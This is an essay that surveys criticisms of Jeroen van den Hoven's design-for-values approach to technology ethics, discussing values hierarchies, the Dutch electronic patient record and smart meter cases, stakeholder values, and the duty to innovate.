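# Criticisms of Jeroen van den Hoven's design-for-values program

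## What van den Hoven proposes

Design for values is an approach to the ethics of technology in which designers explicitly translate moral and social values, such as privacy, safety or justice, into design requirements. What each value requires depends on the context. The approach comes from Delft University of Technology, where the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven is professor of ethics and technology and directs the Delft Digital Ethics Centre. According to the WHO biography *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, he also founded the Dutch Research Council's program on responsible innovation, which he chaired until 2016, and belongs to the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission.

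### Late laws and weak codes

Van den Hoven sets out the program in his chapter *Ethics for the Digital Age* (2017). He begins by arguing that statutes, professional codes of conduct, research review boards, technical standards and formal assessments of new technology are no longer enough, even together, to oversee information technology. In his view, legislation comes too late and too slowly, and codes of conduct are too weak to make up for it. Data protection has both problems, and its lawyers are constantly catching up with new developments in data analysis, sensors and cloud computing.

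The complaint rests on van den Hoven's view that a finished technology is a consolidated set of choices about interfaces, algorithms, protocols, authorization rules and much else. Other people then have to live with these choices, mostly without noticing them. Ethics therefore has to reach the people who make the choices while they are still making them.

Van den Hoven credits Europe's long attention to data protection, reflected in its demanding legislation, with making the continent a birthplace of privacy-enhancing products. In that case, law and design seem to have served the same goal, so the complaint is best read as a case for supplementing regulation rather than replacing it.

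### The design turn

Van den Hoven's proposal has a history in both engineering and philosophy. Engineers at first started with the computer and looked for problems it could solve. In the 1970s and 1980s they began to study users and workplaces, though mostly to make computers user-friendly, keep workers safe and avoid failed investments. Van den Hoven says the values of citizens and patients began to count in their own right only in this century.

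In the introduction to the 2017 collection *Designing in Ethics*, van den Hoven divides the recent history of ethics into three phases. Early in the twentieth century, moral philosophers worked mainly on meta-ethics, the study of what moral terms mean and whether moral claims can be true. From the 1960s they turned to public controversies such as the Vietnam War, civil rights and abortion. This "applied turn" left him dissatisfied, because deducing a prescription from a theory does little to put it into practice. Repeating Kant's view of lying, he remarks, does not make business and finance more honest. He calls the third phase the "design turn", in which philosophers treat ethical considerations as requirements for the design of institutions and technologies. His model is John Rawls, whose principles of justice one can read as requirements that a society's institutions must meet.

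Applied ethics, as van den Hoven portrays it, takes a person with two options, A and B, and asks which to choose. He wants ethicists to ask instead how to change the options so that they include a C that meets every moral requirement. Suppose many people each dump a little waste into a river that supplies drinking water. No one person's waste does harm, but the combined waste pollutes the river, and arguing over blame settles nothing because each contribution is so small. Option C is an enforceable legal duty on each person not to pollute, affordable water treatment, or both. Design in this sense includes lawmaking, so the program does not rely on technology alone.

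In his review of *Designing in Ethics*, Norbert Paulo says it is a caricature to describe applied ethics as stuck with fixed options, and points out that none of the contributors argues for this description in any detail. Applied ethicists such as Norman Daniels, who writes on health care, already look for ways out of real dilemmas. Van den Hoven even likens the design process to reflective equilibrium, Rawls's procedure of adjusting principles and judgments about cases to fit one another, which applied ethicists have used for decades. Paulo would accept "design ethics" as the name of a sub-field, but he sees no "design turn" in applied ethics.

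He seems to be right about the history. A law against pollution is a very old idea that did not require a new phase of ethics. But the objection applies only to the claim of novelty. Someone who doubts that there was a design turn can still hold that engineers should settle questions of privacy before they build. Van den Hoven had also presented design thinking as amplifying moral analysis without replacing it.

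### Four shared claims

Several research groups work along these lines under different names, and van den Hoven lists four claims that they have in common.

Van den Hoven's most basic claim is that technology can embody values. He takes a famous example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on New York's parkways so low that buses could not pass under them, which kept poor and mostly Black residents, who depended on buses, away from Jones Beach. Van den Hoven acknowledges that Moses's intent is disputed, but he keeps the example because there are many others like it. Still, the dispute shows that the claim is imprecise. A low bridge limits people's options whatever its builder intended, but whether it *expresses* racism does seem to depend on his motives. The program mainly requires the claim about effects.

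Some critics dispute even that claim, arguing that use, not design, determines which values a technology realizes. Van den Hoven's Delft colleague van de Poel grants in his survey *Design for values* (2024) that this is partly true. Designers do not fully control what users do, but they determine which actions a product makes available, and that is enough for their choices to matter.

Van den Hoven also claims that the values people build into their designs affect others, often without anyone noticing. Someone who arranges the food in a university lunchroom with the fruit in front and the fried food almost out of reach makes diners more likely to choose the fruit. In his view, search engines, menus and apps similarly influence how people choose and think.

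Van den Hoven also claims that thinking explicitly about these values is morally significant in itself. He argues that no technology is neutral, so if designers decline to discuss values, commercial pressure, routine or bad intentions will determine which values the technology carries, and nobody will have examined the result.

Finally, van den Hoven argues that this thinking has to happen early, when it can still make a difference. He admits that this is harder than it sounds because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which designers can change almost anything early in development but know little about the consequences, and by the time they know more, the design is hard to change. He offers no way around the dilemma. Van de Poel goes further towards an answer by calling for continued monitoring after release and redesign where necessary. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for early reflection,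 since much of the moral work then happens when changes are harder to make.

### Values as requirements

The program is distinctive in treating moral values as engineering requirements. Engineers distinguish functional requirements from non-functional ones, which concern qualities of the whole system, such as its security. Van den Hoven wants moral considerations to enter as non-functional requirements "on a par with functional requirements". The team would then list privacy alongside storage capacity, speed and bandwidth from the first day of the project, and would have to meet the privacy requirement in the same way as the others.

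Values such as "privacy" are too abstract to build directly. Engineers already break abstract requirements into smaller ones until they reach something they can implement, and van den Hoven proposes that they do the same with values. Van de Poel's values hierarchy supplies a scheme for this process, which ends in "moral specs", features concrete enough to build and check. In a medical database, one of these might be a rule about which staff can open which patient's file. Van den Hoven hopes that products could eventually send users honest signals about the values that shaped their design, which would make designers accountable to the people who live with the results.

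### The Dutch patient record

Van den Hoven illustrates the consequences of neglecting values in design with a national electronic patient record in the Netherlands. The upper house of parliament rejected the proposal over privacy and security after ten years of development, lobbying and consultation, and an estimated 300 million euros. He writes that "these problems would probably not have arisen" if the engineers had taken privacy more seriously from the start and built it into the architecture at every level. He pairs this case with a plan for smart electricity meters that met a similar fate.

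The sum is about right, though the state did not lose all of it. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2011), a set of written answers to the lower house, the health minister put spending for 2002–2010 at 305.8 million euros. That included electronic passes for care staff and a system for using citizens' service numbers in health care, both of which remained useful without the record.

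The sentence about privacy is harder to check because it is about what would have happened if the engineers had acted differently. But the senators' reasons for their votes are on record, and the Eerste Kamer's *Stemmingen* (2011), the official report of the vote on 5 April 2011, gives van den Hoven a good deal of support. The rejection was unanimous. Senator Franken, a Christian Democrat, complained that the record had one door at the front and a thousand at the back, since every registered health professional could get in. Senator Slagter-Roukema of the Socialist Party called the system technically unsafe and unfriendly to privacy. A moral specification could have settled rules of access years before.

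Other reasons in the same report fit his diagnosis less well. Franken also thought the project was too ambitious and that trust was lacking. He said the national exchange linking the doctors' systems answered requests for data, while most traffic in health care consists of messages that one practitioner sends to another. When he spoke on a motion to end work on the exchange, he objected that the motion's supporters were punishing the technology for failings in the organization of care. When the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, discussed the defeat, a speaker recalled that senators had also objected that nobody had substantiated the claim that the record would save lives, and that practitioners did not agree on its purpose. Engineers could not have resolved that disagreement by taking privacy seriously.

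Moreover, the senators were voting on a bill, not on a piece of software, and the bill contained some of the protection that privacy needed. The exchange was already running. In the *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2011), a letter to the lower house six days after the vote, the minister reported that the exchange held the service numbers of 8.7 million citizens and connected almost 4,400 care providers. She added that the bill's defeat also meant losing specific legal rules on access, security, supervision and patients' rights.

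The record supports a modest version of the claim. Better design for privacy would have removed one of the main objections, but whether the bill would then have passed is uncertain. Van den Hoven comes close to saying this a few lines later, when he claims only that value-sensitive thinking "at least might have helped" the engineers do a better job. The case also describes a project that failed without the method, which is weaker support than a project that succeeded with it. Successes are hard to find. Van de Poel concedes that there seem to be few good examples in which designers applied such an approach to several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the outcome.

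### Neighboring terms

Writers on the subject, including van den Hoven, use three labels loosely. Value sensitive design is an older approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s in human–computer interaction. It examines the values at stake in a technology through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Van den Hoven has at times adopted the name for his own work. In the abstract of a talk, *Values, Design and Information Technology*, he presents his own conception of ethics as value sensitive design and speaks of "front loading" ethics. Van de Poel instead uses design for values as an umbrella term for Friedman's approach and several others.

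Design for values nevertheless differs in substance from value sensitive design in how much authority it gives to what people happen to value. Van de Poel reports that the literature on value sensitive design defines values by what people find important in life, especially in ethical matters. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *What is Design for Values?* distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability. A product is socially accepted if its stakeholders, the people who use it or are affected by it, go along with it. It is morally acceptable only if it respects all the relevant moral values. Designers should therefore listen to stakeholders and then examine what they hear. If some stakeholders hold racist values, the institute advises that those values should play no part in the design.

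Responsible innovation is broader than either. Van den Hoven defines it as an activity or process which may produce previously unknown physical, conceptual or institutional designs that expand the feasible options for solving a set of moral problems. This generalizes option C, and he thinks it can relieve moral overload, in which an agent cannot meet all their obligations at once. For innovation to be responsible, the people involved must be able to learn their options and the likely consequences, evaluate both against moral values, and use the results as requirements for new technology. Design for values is in effect the method for this last task.

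The program's current statement on AI is *Ethics of AI*, a chapter by Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven in a 2025 Cambridge handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI. Its aim is an ethics that designers can act on while developing a system. They argue that general lists of values are a useful start, but that fraud detection and language technology raise different problems, and the grand theories of moral philosophy often lack the detail to settle either. They therefore combine design for values with mid-level ethical theories, which deal with one domain, such as justice or manipulation, and are less abstract than utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. They also widen the object of design to the socio-technical system, which comprises the technology and the people, rules and institutions around it.

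Critics have raised four objections to this approach. Some deny that values can be translated into requirements at all, or at least without losing much of their meaning. Others say that the method gives designers no way to decide whose values count. Some also say that it allows ethics washing, in which a firm signals moral concern without changing what it does. And some argue that it neglects power because it overrates designer agency, which is designers' freedom to choose values and build them into what they make. Most of these critics were writing against value sensitive design in general, and Paulo is one of the few who criticize van den Hoven by name.

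## Can values be turned into design requirements?

Whether values translate into requirements depends on what happens at each step of van de Poel's values hierarchy.

### How the hierarchy works

Designers first conceptualize the value, defining it closely enough to know what would count as respecting it. Van de Poel regards this step as largely independent of the product. Designers then specify norms for respecting the value in the setting where people will use the product. Finally, they turn the norms into requirements that engineers can build to and test. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) includes one of van de Poel's examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimeters of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimeters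 over at least 65 percent of the area. The institute's blogger complains that the usual diagram of this hierarchy has no level for conceptualization, and adds it as a fourth level.

None of these steps is a deduction, because someone can care about hens and reject the figure of 450 square centimeters without contradicting themselves. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) accept this in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*. They describe the link from the bottom up, saying that designers adopt the lower element "for the sake of" the higher one. The lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Each link needs its own argument from the circumstances, and people may dispute it. They can use the hierarchy to find where they disagree, but they have to supply the arguments themselves.

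### The smart meter

Van den Hoven describes a plan to put a smart electricity meter in every Dutch home. The meters would help electricity companies predict and flatten peaks in demand. They could also take a reading every seven seconds and store it in the companies' databases. These readings would reveal much about life in the home and, with some effort, which film someone had watched. The upper house blocked the plan in 2009.

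For this case, van den Hoven puts privacy at the top of a hierarchy, and near the bottom he cites technical work on encrypted metering to show that designers can build privacy in. The steps given here between the two are illustrative and not his own. If the designers understand privacy as keeping certain facts from others, a norm might be that the supplier may learn how much a household owes and how much power a neighborhood is using, but not when a particular household uses it. To serve this norm, the designers could require that the meters encrypt their frequent readings and that the supplier can decrypt only the total for a group of homes.

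Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so a company can total the meter readings from several homes without seeing any individual reading. In a suitable scheme, combining the encrypted readings E(a) and E(b) gives E(a + b), the encrypted sum. Engineers would still have to decide who holds the keys and how many homes go into each total, since a total for two homes hides very little.

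A change in the law eventually got the meters through parliament. According to Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, the bill that the senate passed in February 2011 made the meter voluntary and ended continuous readings. Companies could read it only for billing, when someone moved house, and where technical management required it. Van den Hoven counts lawmaking as design, so he can count these rules as design requirements too. But the original bill had problems besides privacy. A speaker in the Eerste Kamer cited a Tilburg University report that the bill conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights, and added that the minister herself was not certain of the hoped-for 2 percent energy saving.

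The worked example depends on four assumptions. Artifacts must be able to embody values. A value must keep its meaning when designers turn it into requirements. A product that meets those requirements must realize the value when people use it. And designers must be able to settle the values early, while they can still change the product.

### Can an artifact embody a value?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that values can be turned into design requirements. He argues that values belong to people, who put tools to good or bad use, and that inanimate objects have none. He is criticizing the general idea of value-laden technology, not van den Hoven in particular.

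Robert Moses's overpasses are a poor answer to Pitt, because their effects are in dispute as well as Moses's motives. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the parkways' rules already excluded buses. If so, the low bridges added little to that exclusion.

Van de Poel developed a more careful account with Peter Kroes. An artifact embodies a value if its designers intended it to serve that value and their design means that it tends to do so when used properly. A sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife does not embody killing, although someone can kill with it, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its designers meant it to serve well-being.

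Unintended harm is the difficult case. Suppose a system that recommends content regularly shuts customers into filter bubbles. Van de Poel's account implies that the system does not embody untruth, since no designer aimed at untruth. He adds that once the harm recurs, the designers have a duty to redesign the system.

This fits badly with van den Hoven's own view that a technology can favor one conception of the good life over another "whether this was intended or not". An alternative from Michael Klenk, his co-author on the 2025 chapter, fits that view better because it considers the actions a technology makes available rather than its designers' intentions. Van de Poel objects that artifacts would then embody far too many values, since a knife, for example, can be used to kill.

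The program does not have to settle whether artifacts can embody values. If Pitt is right that they cannot, "the meter embodies privacy" is a loose way of saying that a company using the meter as designed cannot find out when a family is at home. Engineers can still build that meter, and residents still have reason to want it.

### Does the value keep its meaning?

In the worked example, privacy meant secrecy. Van de Poel describes a second conception, on which privacy is control over who receives one's information and for what purpose. On this view, residents should be able to send detailed readings to an energy adviser if they want to. The meter then needs a way to release individual readings, a screen for giving and withdrawing consent, and a record of each choice. A meter built for secrecy would deliberately omit the first of these. Unlike secrecy, control also raises the question of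 who should hold it when several people share a meter. If the account holder controls the readings, that person can follow the movements of everyone else in the house.

Van de Poel mentions a third conception, contextual integrity, which requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. The 2011 law's list of permitted purposes resembles this conception, while the right to refuse a meter resembles control. People who agree on control can still disagree about the design requirement. The computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argued in Privacy First's commentary that residents should have to opt in, whereas the law let them opt out.

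Van den Hoven accepts this difficulty and treats it as work for designers. In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) use autonomous weapons to show how serious it can be. If someone must be responsible for what a weapon does, someone must control it. Robert Sparrow takes control to require that a person can causally influence the outcome, which seems to rule out every autonomous weapon. Johannes Himmelreich counts a commander as in control if, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. Some autonomous weapons could pass that test, so whether engineers can meet the requirement at all depends on which conception of control they use.

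Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven propose conceptual engineering, the deliberate design, assessment and revision of concepts, as a way to choose between conceptions. Designers first find out what a concept currently does for the people who use it. They then ask whether it should do that, and finally look for the conception that would do it best in the new setting. They may keep an existing conception, borrow one from elsewhere or create a new one.

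Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's main example is a social network that must respect its users' freedom. If freedom is the absence of obstacles, the network should interfere as little as possible. If it is self-determination, the network should help users pursue their own goals. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven reject both conceptions, because a company could satisfy either and still have the power to interfere whenever it liked. They instead borrow from political philosophy the conception of freedom as non-domination, which implies that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. From this they derive a norm that the network should be decentralized and a requirement that it use blockchain or a similar technique.

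The argument is attractive, but it depends on the assumption that the function of calling someone free is to indicate that the person stands in a desirable relation to the powerful. This assumption is openly left undefended. Once readers grant it, non-domination is almost certain to be the preferred account of freedom. Someone who thinks the concept's function is to protect people from meddling would prefer a different account. The same would happen with the meter, where the choice between secrecy and control would become a choice between two accounts of what privacy is for. Conceptual engineering usefully clarifies what the dispute is about, but does not settle it.

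Some meaning can also be lost because the specification never included it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Engineers can specify a safe angle and speed. But when a nurse lifts patients, she also builds a relationship with them that helps them be honest about their symptoms and take their medicine. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want designers to study the existing practice before deciding what to automate. They also agree with critics in computer science that no formula captures the whole meaning of a concept such as fairness.

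Their remedy is to specify requirements repeatedly with stakeholders. Designers define the values and identify the people affected, investigate those people's needs and experiences, build a prototype, and repeat the process when it exposes a problem. They use interviews, imagined scenarios and joint prototyping, and they treat a participant's silence as a reason to pause. A trial of the meter might show that residents want to see their own detailed use, and the designers would then revisit the norm. If no design satisfies an important norm, the authors accept that introducing AI in that setting would be harmful and that designers should reject it. Van de Poel's hierarchy is narrower. When an audience member asked whether it would be better not to design a battery cage at all, he replied that the question mattered morally but that his approach did not cover it.

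Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open how to judge whether stakeholders agree, who decides when there have been enough rounds, and whether an outside body should certify the process. Unless these questions are answered, a firm could stop at whichever round suited it.

Stakeholders also usually respond to values that someone else has already defined. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), researchers asked people about system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a language model. Participants chose up to five values for each of three topics from a list of thirteen, then rated all thirteen. The list included descriptions, so much of the work of defining the values was done before participants gave their opinions.

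Designers in other fields have adopted the hierarchy with similar reservations. In *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*, Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026) use it to find out whether a community and a developer disagree over values, norms or design characteristics, but warn that designers may not be able to translate every value into a design characteristic. Using the hierarchy to locate disagreement is less demanding than using it to generate requirements, and seems safer.

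### Do the requirements deliver the value?

Even if designers have chosen a conception of a value and met every requirement, people may use the product in ways that defeat the purpose. Efficient light bulbs saved less energy than their designers expected because people installed more lamps in more places. Similarly, a supplier with privacy-friendly meters could offer a discount to customers who install a second device that sends detailed readings. The supplier would then know when those customers were at home, even though the meter met its specification.

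The underlying difficulty is that engineers test components, but whether a design achieves a value such as privacy or sustainability depends on the whole socio-technical system. When listeners raised this at the 2018 lecture, van de Poel first answered that specification would probably still work for such systems but assessment might be harder. He recommends testing prototypes, including in unexpected uses, and monitoring after release.

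Machine learning makes it harder to turn values into design requirements. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. The designers want it to be free from bias, so they exclude ethnicity and postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity, and correct the training data. The network may still learn what amounts to a biased rule, which nobody wrote and inspectors may not be able to find. Umbrello and van de Poel would train the network for fairness as well as for detecting fraud, release it in stages and monitor it throughout its life. They accept that some values may call for avoiding certain techniques altogether.

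In the 2025 chapter, Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven concede that designers cannot easily verify that an AI system's behavior matches the intended values, because the workings of such systems are opaque. They want requirements precise enough to check, such as a minimum number of people who share the same recorded attributes in an anonymized dataset. But they warn that optimizing for the wrong measure of fairness can harm vulnerable groups in the long run. A system can therefore meet a precise fairness requirement and still harm the people the requirement was meant to protect.

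Their better answer is to put some requirements outside the model. An insurer in New Zealand automatically pays every claim that its AI approves and sends every potential rejection to a person for full review. Almost 95 percent of applicants are accepted nearly instantly, and anyone who is refused gets reasons and a named person to hold accountable. The insurer can do this without explaining the network's decisions. The chapter acknowledges that the arrangement works because fraud is rare and the insurer can afford mistaken payments, so a hospital could not copy it for diagnoses.

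Recent work on language models has made progress, but the same gap remains. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) contrasts traditional software, in which programmers can encode a value deterministically, with language models, which learn values as probabilities from large datasets. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) uses value sensitive design to turn expectations about responsible AI into constraints that engineers can audit. However, these constraints govern a model's documentation, so a model that meets them can still behave badly.

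*VALCON* (2026) comes closer to measuring behavior by breaking abstract values into 158 precepts and testing how consistently models respect values across different roles. The precepts influenced models' answers in Chinese and English and in three national contexts, but the effect varied by country. Specifying values can evidently steer a language model, but no list of precepts can settle whether a model that does well on it will respect privacy or dignity in a conversation nobody anticipated.

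### Can designers settle the values early?

The Collingridge dilemma is that designers know least about a technology's effects when they can most easily change its design. This is a bigger problem for some technologies than for others. Anyone who knew that the smart meter could take a reading every seven seconds could have predicted the objection to it. The reaction to Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and internet access, was harder to predict. Google promised not to offer face recognition, but people felt intruded upon even when the glasses were not recording. They learned from this that privacy concerned shared space as well as data.

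Van de Poel calls this a change in how people conceptualize a value and distinguishes it from four other kinds of value change. New values can emerge, as sustainability did in the twentieth century. An existing value can become relevant to a technology, as health did when wind turbines disturbed people nearby. Priorities can shift, as when car designers began to pay more attention to pedestrians. Finally, the specification alone can change, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages. Animal welfare was not a new value, but the old figures for hens no longer sufficed after the ban.

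The Delft group admits a weakness in existing approaches, which tend to treat values as static (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, *Value Change and Technological Design*, 2023). The paper recommends anticipating changes through scenarios, monitoring products in use, and designing for change. Designers can make a product adaptable, so that its configuration can change, or flexible, so that people can use it in several ways. They can also make it robust, so that it is good enough under several sets of values rather than the best under one.

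These strategies have drawbacks. An adaptable smart meter would accept new software, so engineers could tighten its privacy protection later, but a company could also use an update to switch detailed readings back on. Residents who want a firm guarantee may prefer a meter that nobody can alter, though engineers then could not adapt it to a new idea of privacy.

Marianne Boenink and Olya Kudina raised a deeper objection in 2020. They argued that writers on responsible innovation treat values as ready-made, to be identified and then applied, when values take shape and keep changing through what people do. They were criticizing accounts other than van den Hoven's, but their argument applies to any hierarchy with a finished value at the top. Van den Hoven does not seem to have replied to them in print. His work with Aizenberg partly meets the objection, since repeated rounds with stakeholders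 let a value's meaning develop during design.

Boenink and Kudina are probably right that interviews conducted before the meter exists won't reveal everything that privacy at home comes to mean. But the meter has to ship with some rule about who can read it, so its designers need to choose a provisional one and record their reasons. They can improve the rule later by observing how families live with the meter.

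## Whose values count, and what happens when they conflict?

The designers of a smart meter could interview thousands of households and still not know what the meter ought to do. The interviews would show what residents want, but not whether they have good reason to want it or how much the supplier's wishes should count against theirs.

### From "is" to "ought"

Noëmi Manders-Huits argues in her Delft doctoral thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (2010, submitted under the name Huits), that Batya Friedman's version of value sensitive design risks treating what people value as what they ought to value. Designers may find out which values stakeholders hold and then assume they know what to build. Manders-Huits is a collaborator of van den Hoven, who supervised the thesis and has written with her on value sensitive design.

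Friedman and her colleagues accept that facts do not entail values, but they also write that values depend on "the interests and desires of human beings" in a particular culture. Huits replies that this is a sociological conception of values, not an ethical one. A desire is a fact about someone, and it does not follow that anyone ought to satisfy it.

Huits imagines a system that advises patients with aneurysms. They fill in an online questionnaire and receive a recommendation, but cannot see how the system reached it or what the alternatives were. If a survey found that many of these patients feared for their autonomy, the designers still would not know whether the patients understood the system, what each of them meant by autonomy, or whether the fear justified changing the design. A real survey of web users by Friedman, Helen Nissenbaum and colleagues had a similar problem. It found that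 67 percent of users feared for security and 49 percent for privacy, but Huits points out that the research did not properly define either term. Better definitions would have helped, but the percentages still could not have shown that security matters more than privacy.

Huits also doubts that designers can always tell who the stakeholders are. A complex technology affects many people indirectly, and the method gives no criterion for when designers have consulted enough of them. She wants design teams to state their ethical aims and theory, explain whose values they are considering, and include a "values advocate" who questions their choices.

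Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, take up the demand for an explicit theory and discuss what sort it should be. They reject grand theories because a principle such as maximizing utility is too indeterminate to settle most design questions. They also reject reasoning purely from case to case, because designers need a principle to tell which similarities between cases matter. They prefer mid-level theories, such as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles for biomedical ethics. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. Designers make a principle usable by specifying who must do what, for whom and in which circumstances.

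Jacobs and Huldtgren expect people who disagree about the foundations of ethics to agree on more specific principles. A Kantian and a utilitarian, for example, can both insist that researchers respect their subjects' autonomy. But Jacobs and Huldtgren let practitioners choose the ethical theory, so a team could pick whichever one justified its product. That team would at least have a choice to defend, unlike one that only reports survey results. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020), Jacobs later chose to draw on the capability approach, which judges arrangements by what people are really able to do and be.

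The objection has less force against van den Hoven, who does not treat stakeholders' opinions as the last word. In *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology*, he defends wide reflective equilibrium, a version of Rawls's procedure that also takes in background theories, as the best way to justify moral judgments. He thinks it keeps the ideal of public justification without treating ethics as an algorithm. Huits remarks that the method is contested for its lack of clarity. The method also allows two careful teams to start from different convictions and end with different but equally coherent views. It lets van den Hoven avoid deriving "ought" from "is", but he still needs a way to deal with disagreement.

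### Are any values universal?

Friedman's approach gives designers a list of values to start from. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, the list has thirteen entries, including privacy, trust, autonomy, informed consent, courtesy, calmness and environmental sustainability. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that researchers who arrive with such a list project it onto the people they study, and wanted researchers to discover values in the setting itself. Researchers who look for the listed values will probably find them and may miss others that matter in that setting.

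Friedman and her co-author David Hendry call the list a heuristic and admit it is incomplete. But researchers still work from lists, as in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a 2026 study of system prompts. Manders-Huits's objection applies to that study too, since a company that knew which values its users preferred would still have to decide whether to follow them.

In 2012 Alan Borning and Michael Muller criticized the authority that researchers claim. Jacobs and Huldtgren report that the pair argued that practitioners of value sensitive design often write in a disembodied voice, which makes their own assumptions sound impartial. Borning and Muller also argued that the approach does not need to take a position on whether some values are universal. Borning had himself helped Friedman develop the approach.

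The approach has since moved in their direction. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* traces the change from vague sympathy for universal values in the early 2000s, to certainty that some values are universal, to Friedman and Hendry's later statement that the approach "does not articulate a definitive answer". This last position is more honest, but it gives little help to a team designing one product for several cultures.

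An earlier compromise held that some values are universal but take different forms in different places. Huits calls this buck-passing. Every culture may endorse human dignity, but people in one may take it to require equal treatment, while people in another use it to justify treating women and men differently. Designers of something that crosses borders, such as the internet, then have to choose between the two interpretations, and they cannot settle the choice by appealing to dignity.

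In his 2017 chapter, Van den Hoven responds to two objections, which he calls "moralism" and "relativism". The first is that designers should not build values into technology at all, and the second is that they have no justification for building in some values and not others. He concedes that research seems to find no coherent and stable set of European values, let alone global ones. He answers both objections by arguing that no technology is neutral, so designers who avoid choosing values leave the choice to market forces or routine. He thinks it is better to make the values explicit, see how they work out in practice and adjust.

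This is a good answer to the charge of moralism, but it does not answer the charge of relativism. Suppose a team designing a phone for teenagers cannot agree on whether parents should be able to read their children's messages. Leaving the feature out does not avoid the question, because that favors the teenagers' privacy over parental supervision. But the team still has no reason to prefer one to the other. Making the choice explicit does at least let parents and teenagers see it and object. In the same chapter, however, van den Hoven asks for technology that accords with "our shared moral values", and the relativist doubts that there are enough shared values to design with.

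### Rights, theories and scrutiny

In 2020, Van den Hoven and Evgeni Aizenberg took their values from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, putting human dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity at the top of the hierarchy. Public institutions agreed on the Charter, so a design team cannot tailor it to a product. It also protects people whose views would be in the minority in a survey.

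The Charter does not solve the problem of justification. Europe's adoption of a right is also a fact, and moral reasons are still needed to explain why that right should bind a designer elsewhere. People who accept the same rights may disagree about what dignity requires, as Manders-Huits's example shows. Rights also conflict. European law allows proportionate limits on most of them, but courts usually judge proportionality after a complaint, while designers have to judge it before anyone has used the product.

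In 2025 van den Hoven and two co-authors used mid-level theories to justify the values that stakeholders name and to specify what those values mean. This comes close to what Jacobs and Huldtgren had asked for. Such theories should help designers see why the same fault can matter more in one setting than in another. For example, bias in a system for detecting benefit fraud can matter more than bias in a system for approving bank loans, because people in need have a right to benefits, while nobody has a right to a loan.

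But the theories van den Hoven and his co-authors mention, including Rawls's theory of justice and Richard Posner's economic theory of law, can lead to different designs. A designer who follows Rawls would ask how a credit-scoring system affects the people who are worst off, while one who follows Posner would ask whether it allocates money efficiently. If the most accurate system also refuses more loans to poor applicants, the two designers might build different systems, each supported by a respectable theory. Jacobs and Huldtgren's hope that theories converge at this level therefore seems too optimistic.

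The Delft Design for Values Institute's rule that designers must scrutinize stakeholders' values is the right response to the step from "is" to "ought". Racist values are easy to reject under this rule, but other values are harder to classify. The institute defines a moral value as one "whose promotion is supported by moral reasons", so designers need to know what counts as a moral reason before they can apply the test. It lists well-being as a moral value and affordability as something stakeholders value that is not necessarily a moral value, but the two are hard to separate for a family that cannot pay to heat its home.

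A team that followed these answers could not build a prejudice into its design just because its customers shared it, and it would have to give reasons that outsiders could examine. But the answers still allow many defensible values and do not rank them.

### The duty to innovate

Even defensible values can conflict, which creates moral overload. According to *Dilemma of Moral Overload*, a page from a TU Delft online course, engineers often face this problem because they may want both to prevent terrorism and to protect privacy, or both to create jobs and to protect the environment.

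Van den Hoven responds that when people cannot meet two obligations together now, but could innovate so that they can meet both later, they have an obligation to innovate. He calls this a second-order obligation because its purpose is to let people fulfill more of their ordinary, first-order obligations. His examples are technology that reconciles privacy with national security and technology that reconciles economic growth with sustainability.

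The principle is attractive because it stops people from treating a dilemma as fixed when they could change the circumstances that cause it. It also fits the common experience of choosing well in a dilemma and still leaving a duty unfulfilled, which philosophers call moral residue. An innovation could spare the next person that experience.

Philosophers usually hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Van den Hoven says that the duty to innovate is an exception, because people may have it even when success is not guaranteed. This fits awkwardly with his own principle, which applies only where "we can bring about change by innovation". If that condition holds, the duty does imply "can", and if it need not hold, people could have a duty to invent something that cannot exist. A better version would be a duty to try wherever there is a reasonable prospect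 of success. People are able to try, so this duty needs no exception, and others can judge whether a company made a serious attempt.

Some people regard such innovations as mere "technical fixes" that do not solve moral problems. Van den Hoven expressly takes no stance on this, but the worry is serious. Software could, for example, search every traveler's records for signs of terrorism and show officials only the suspicious ones. This would reconcile security with privacy if privacy means keeping facts from officials. But someone who thinks the state should not screen innocent people at all would say the software had not solved the moral problem.

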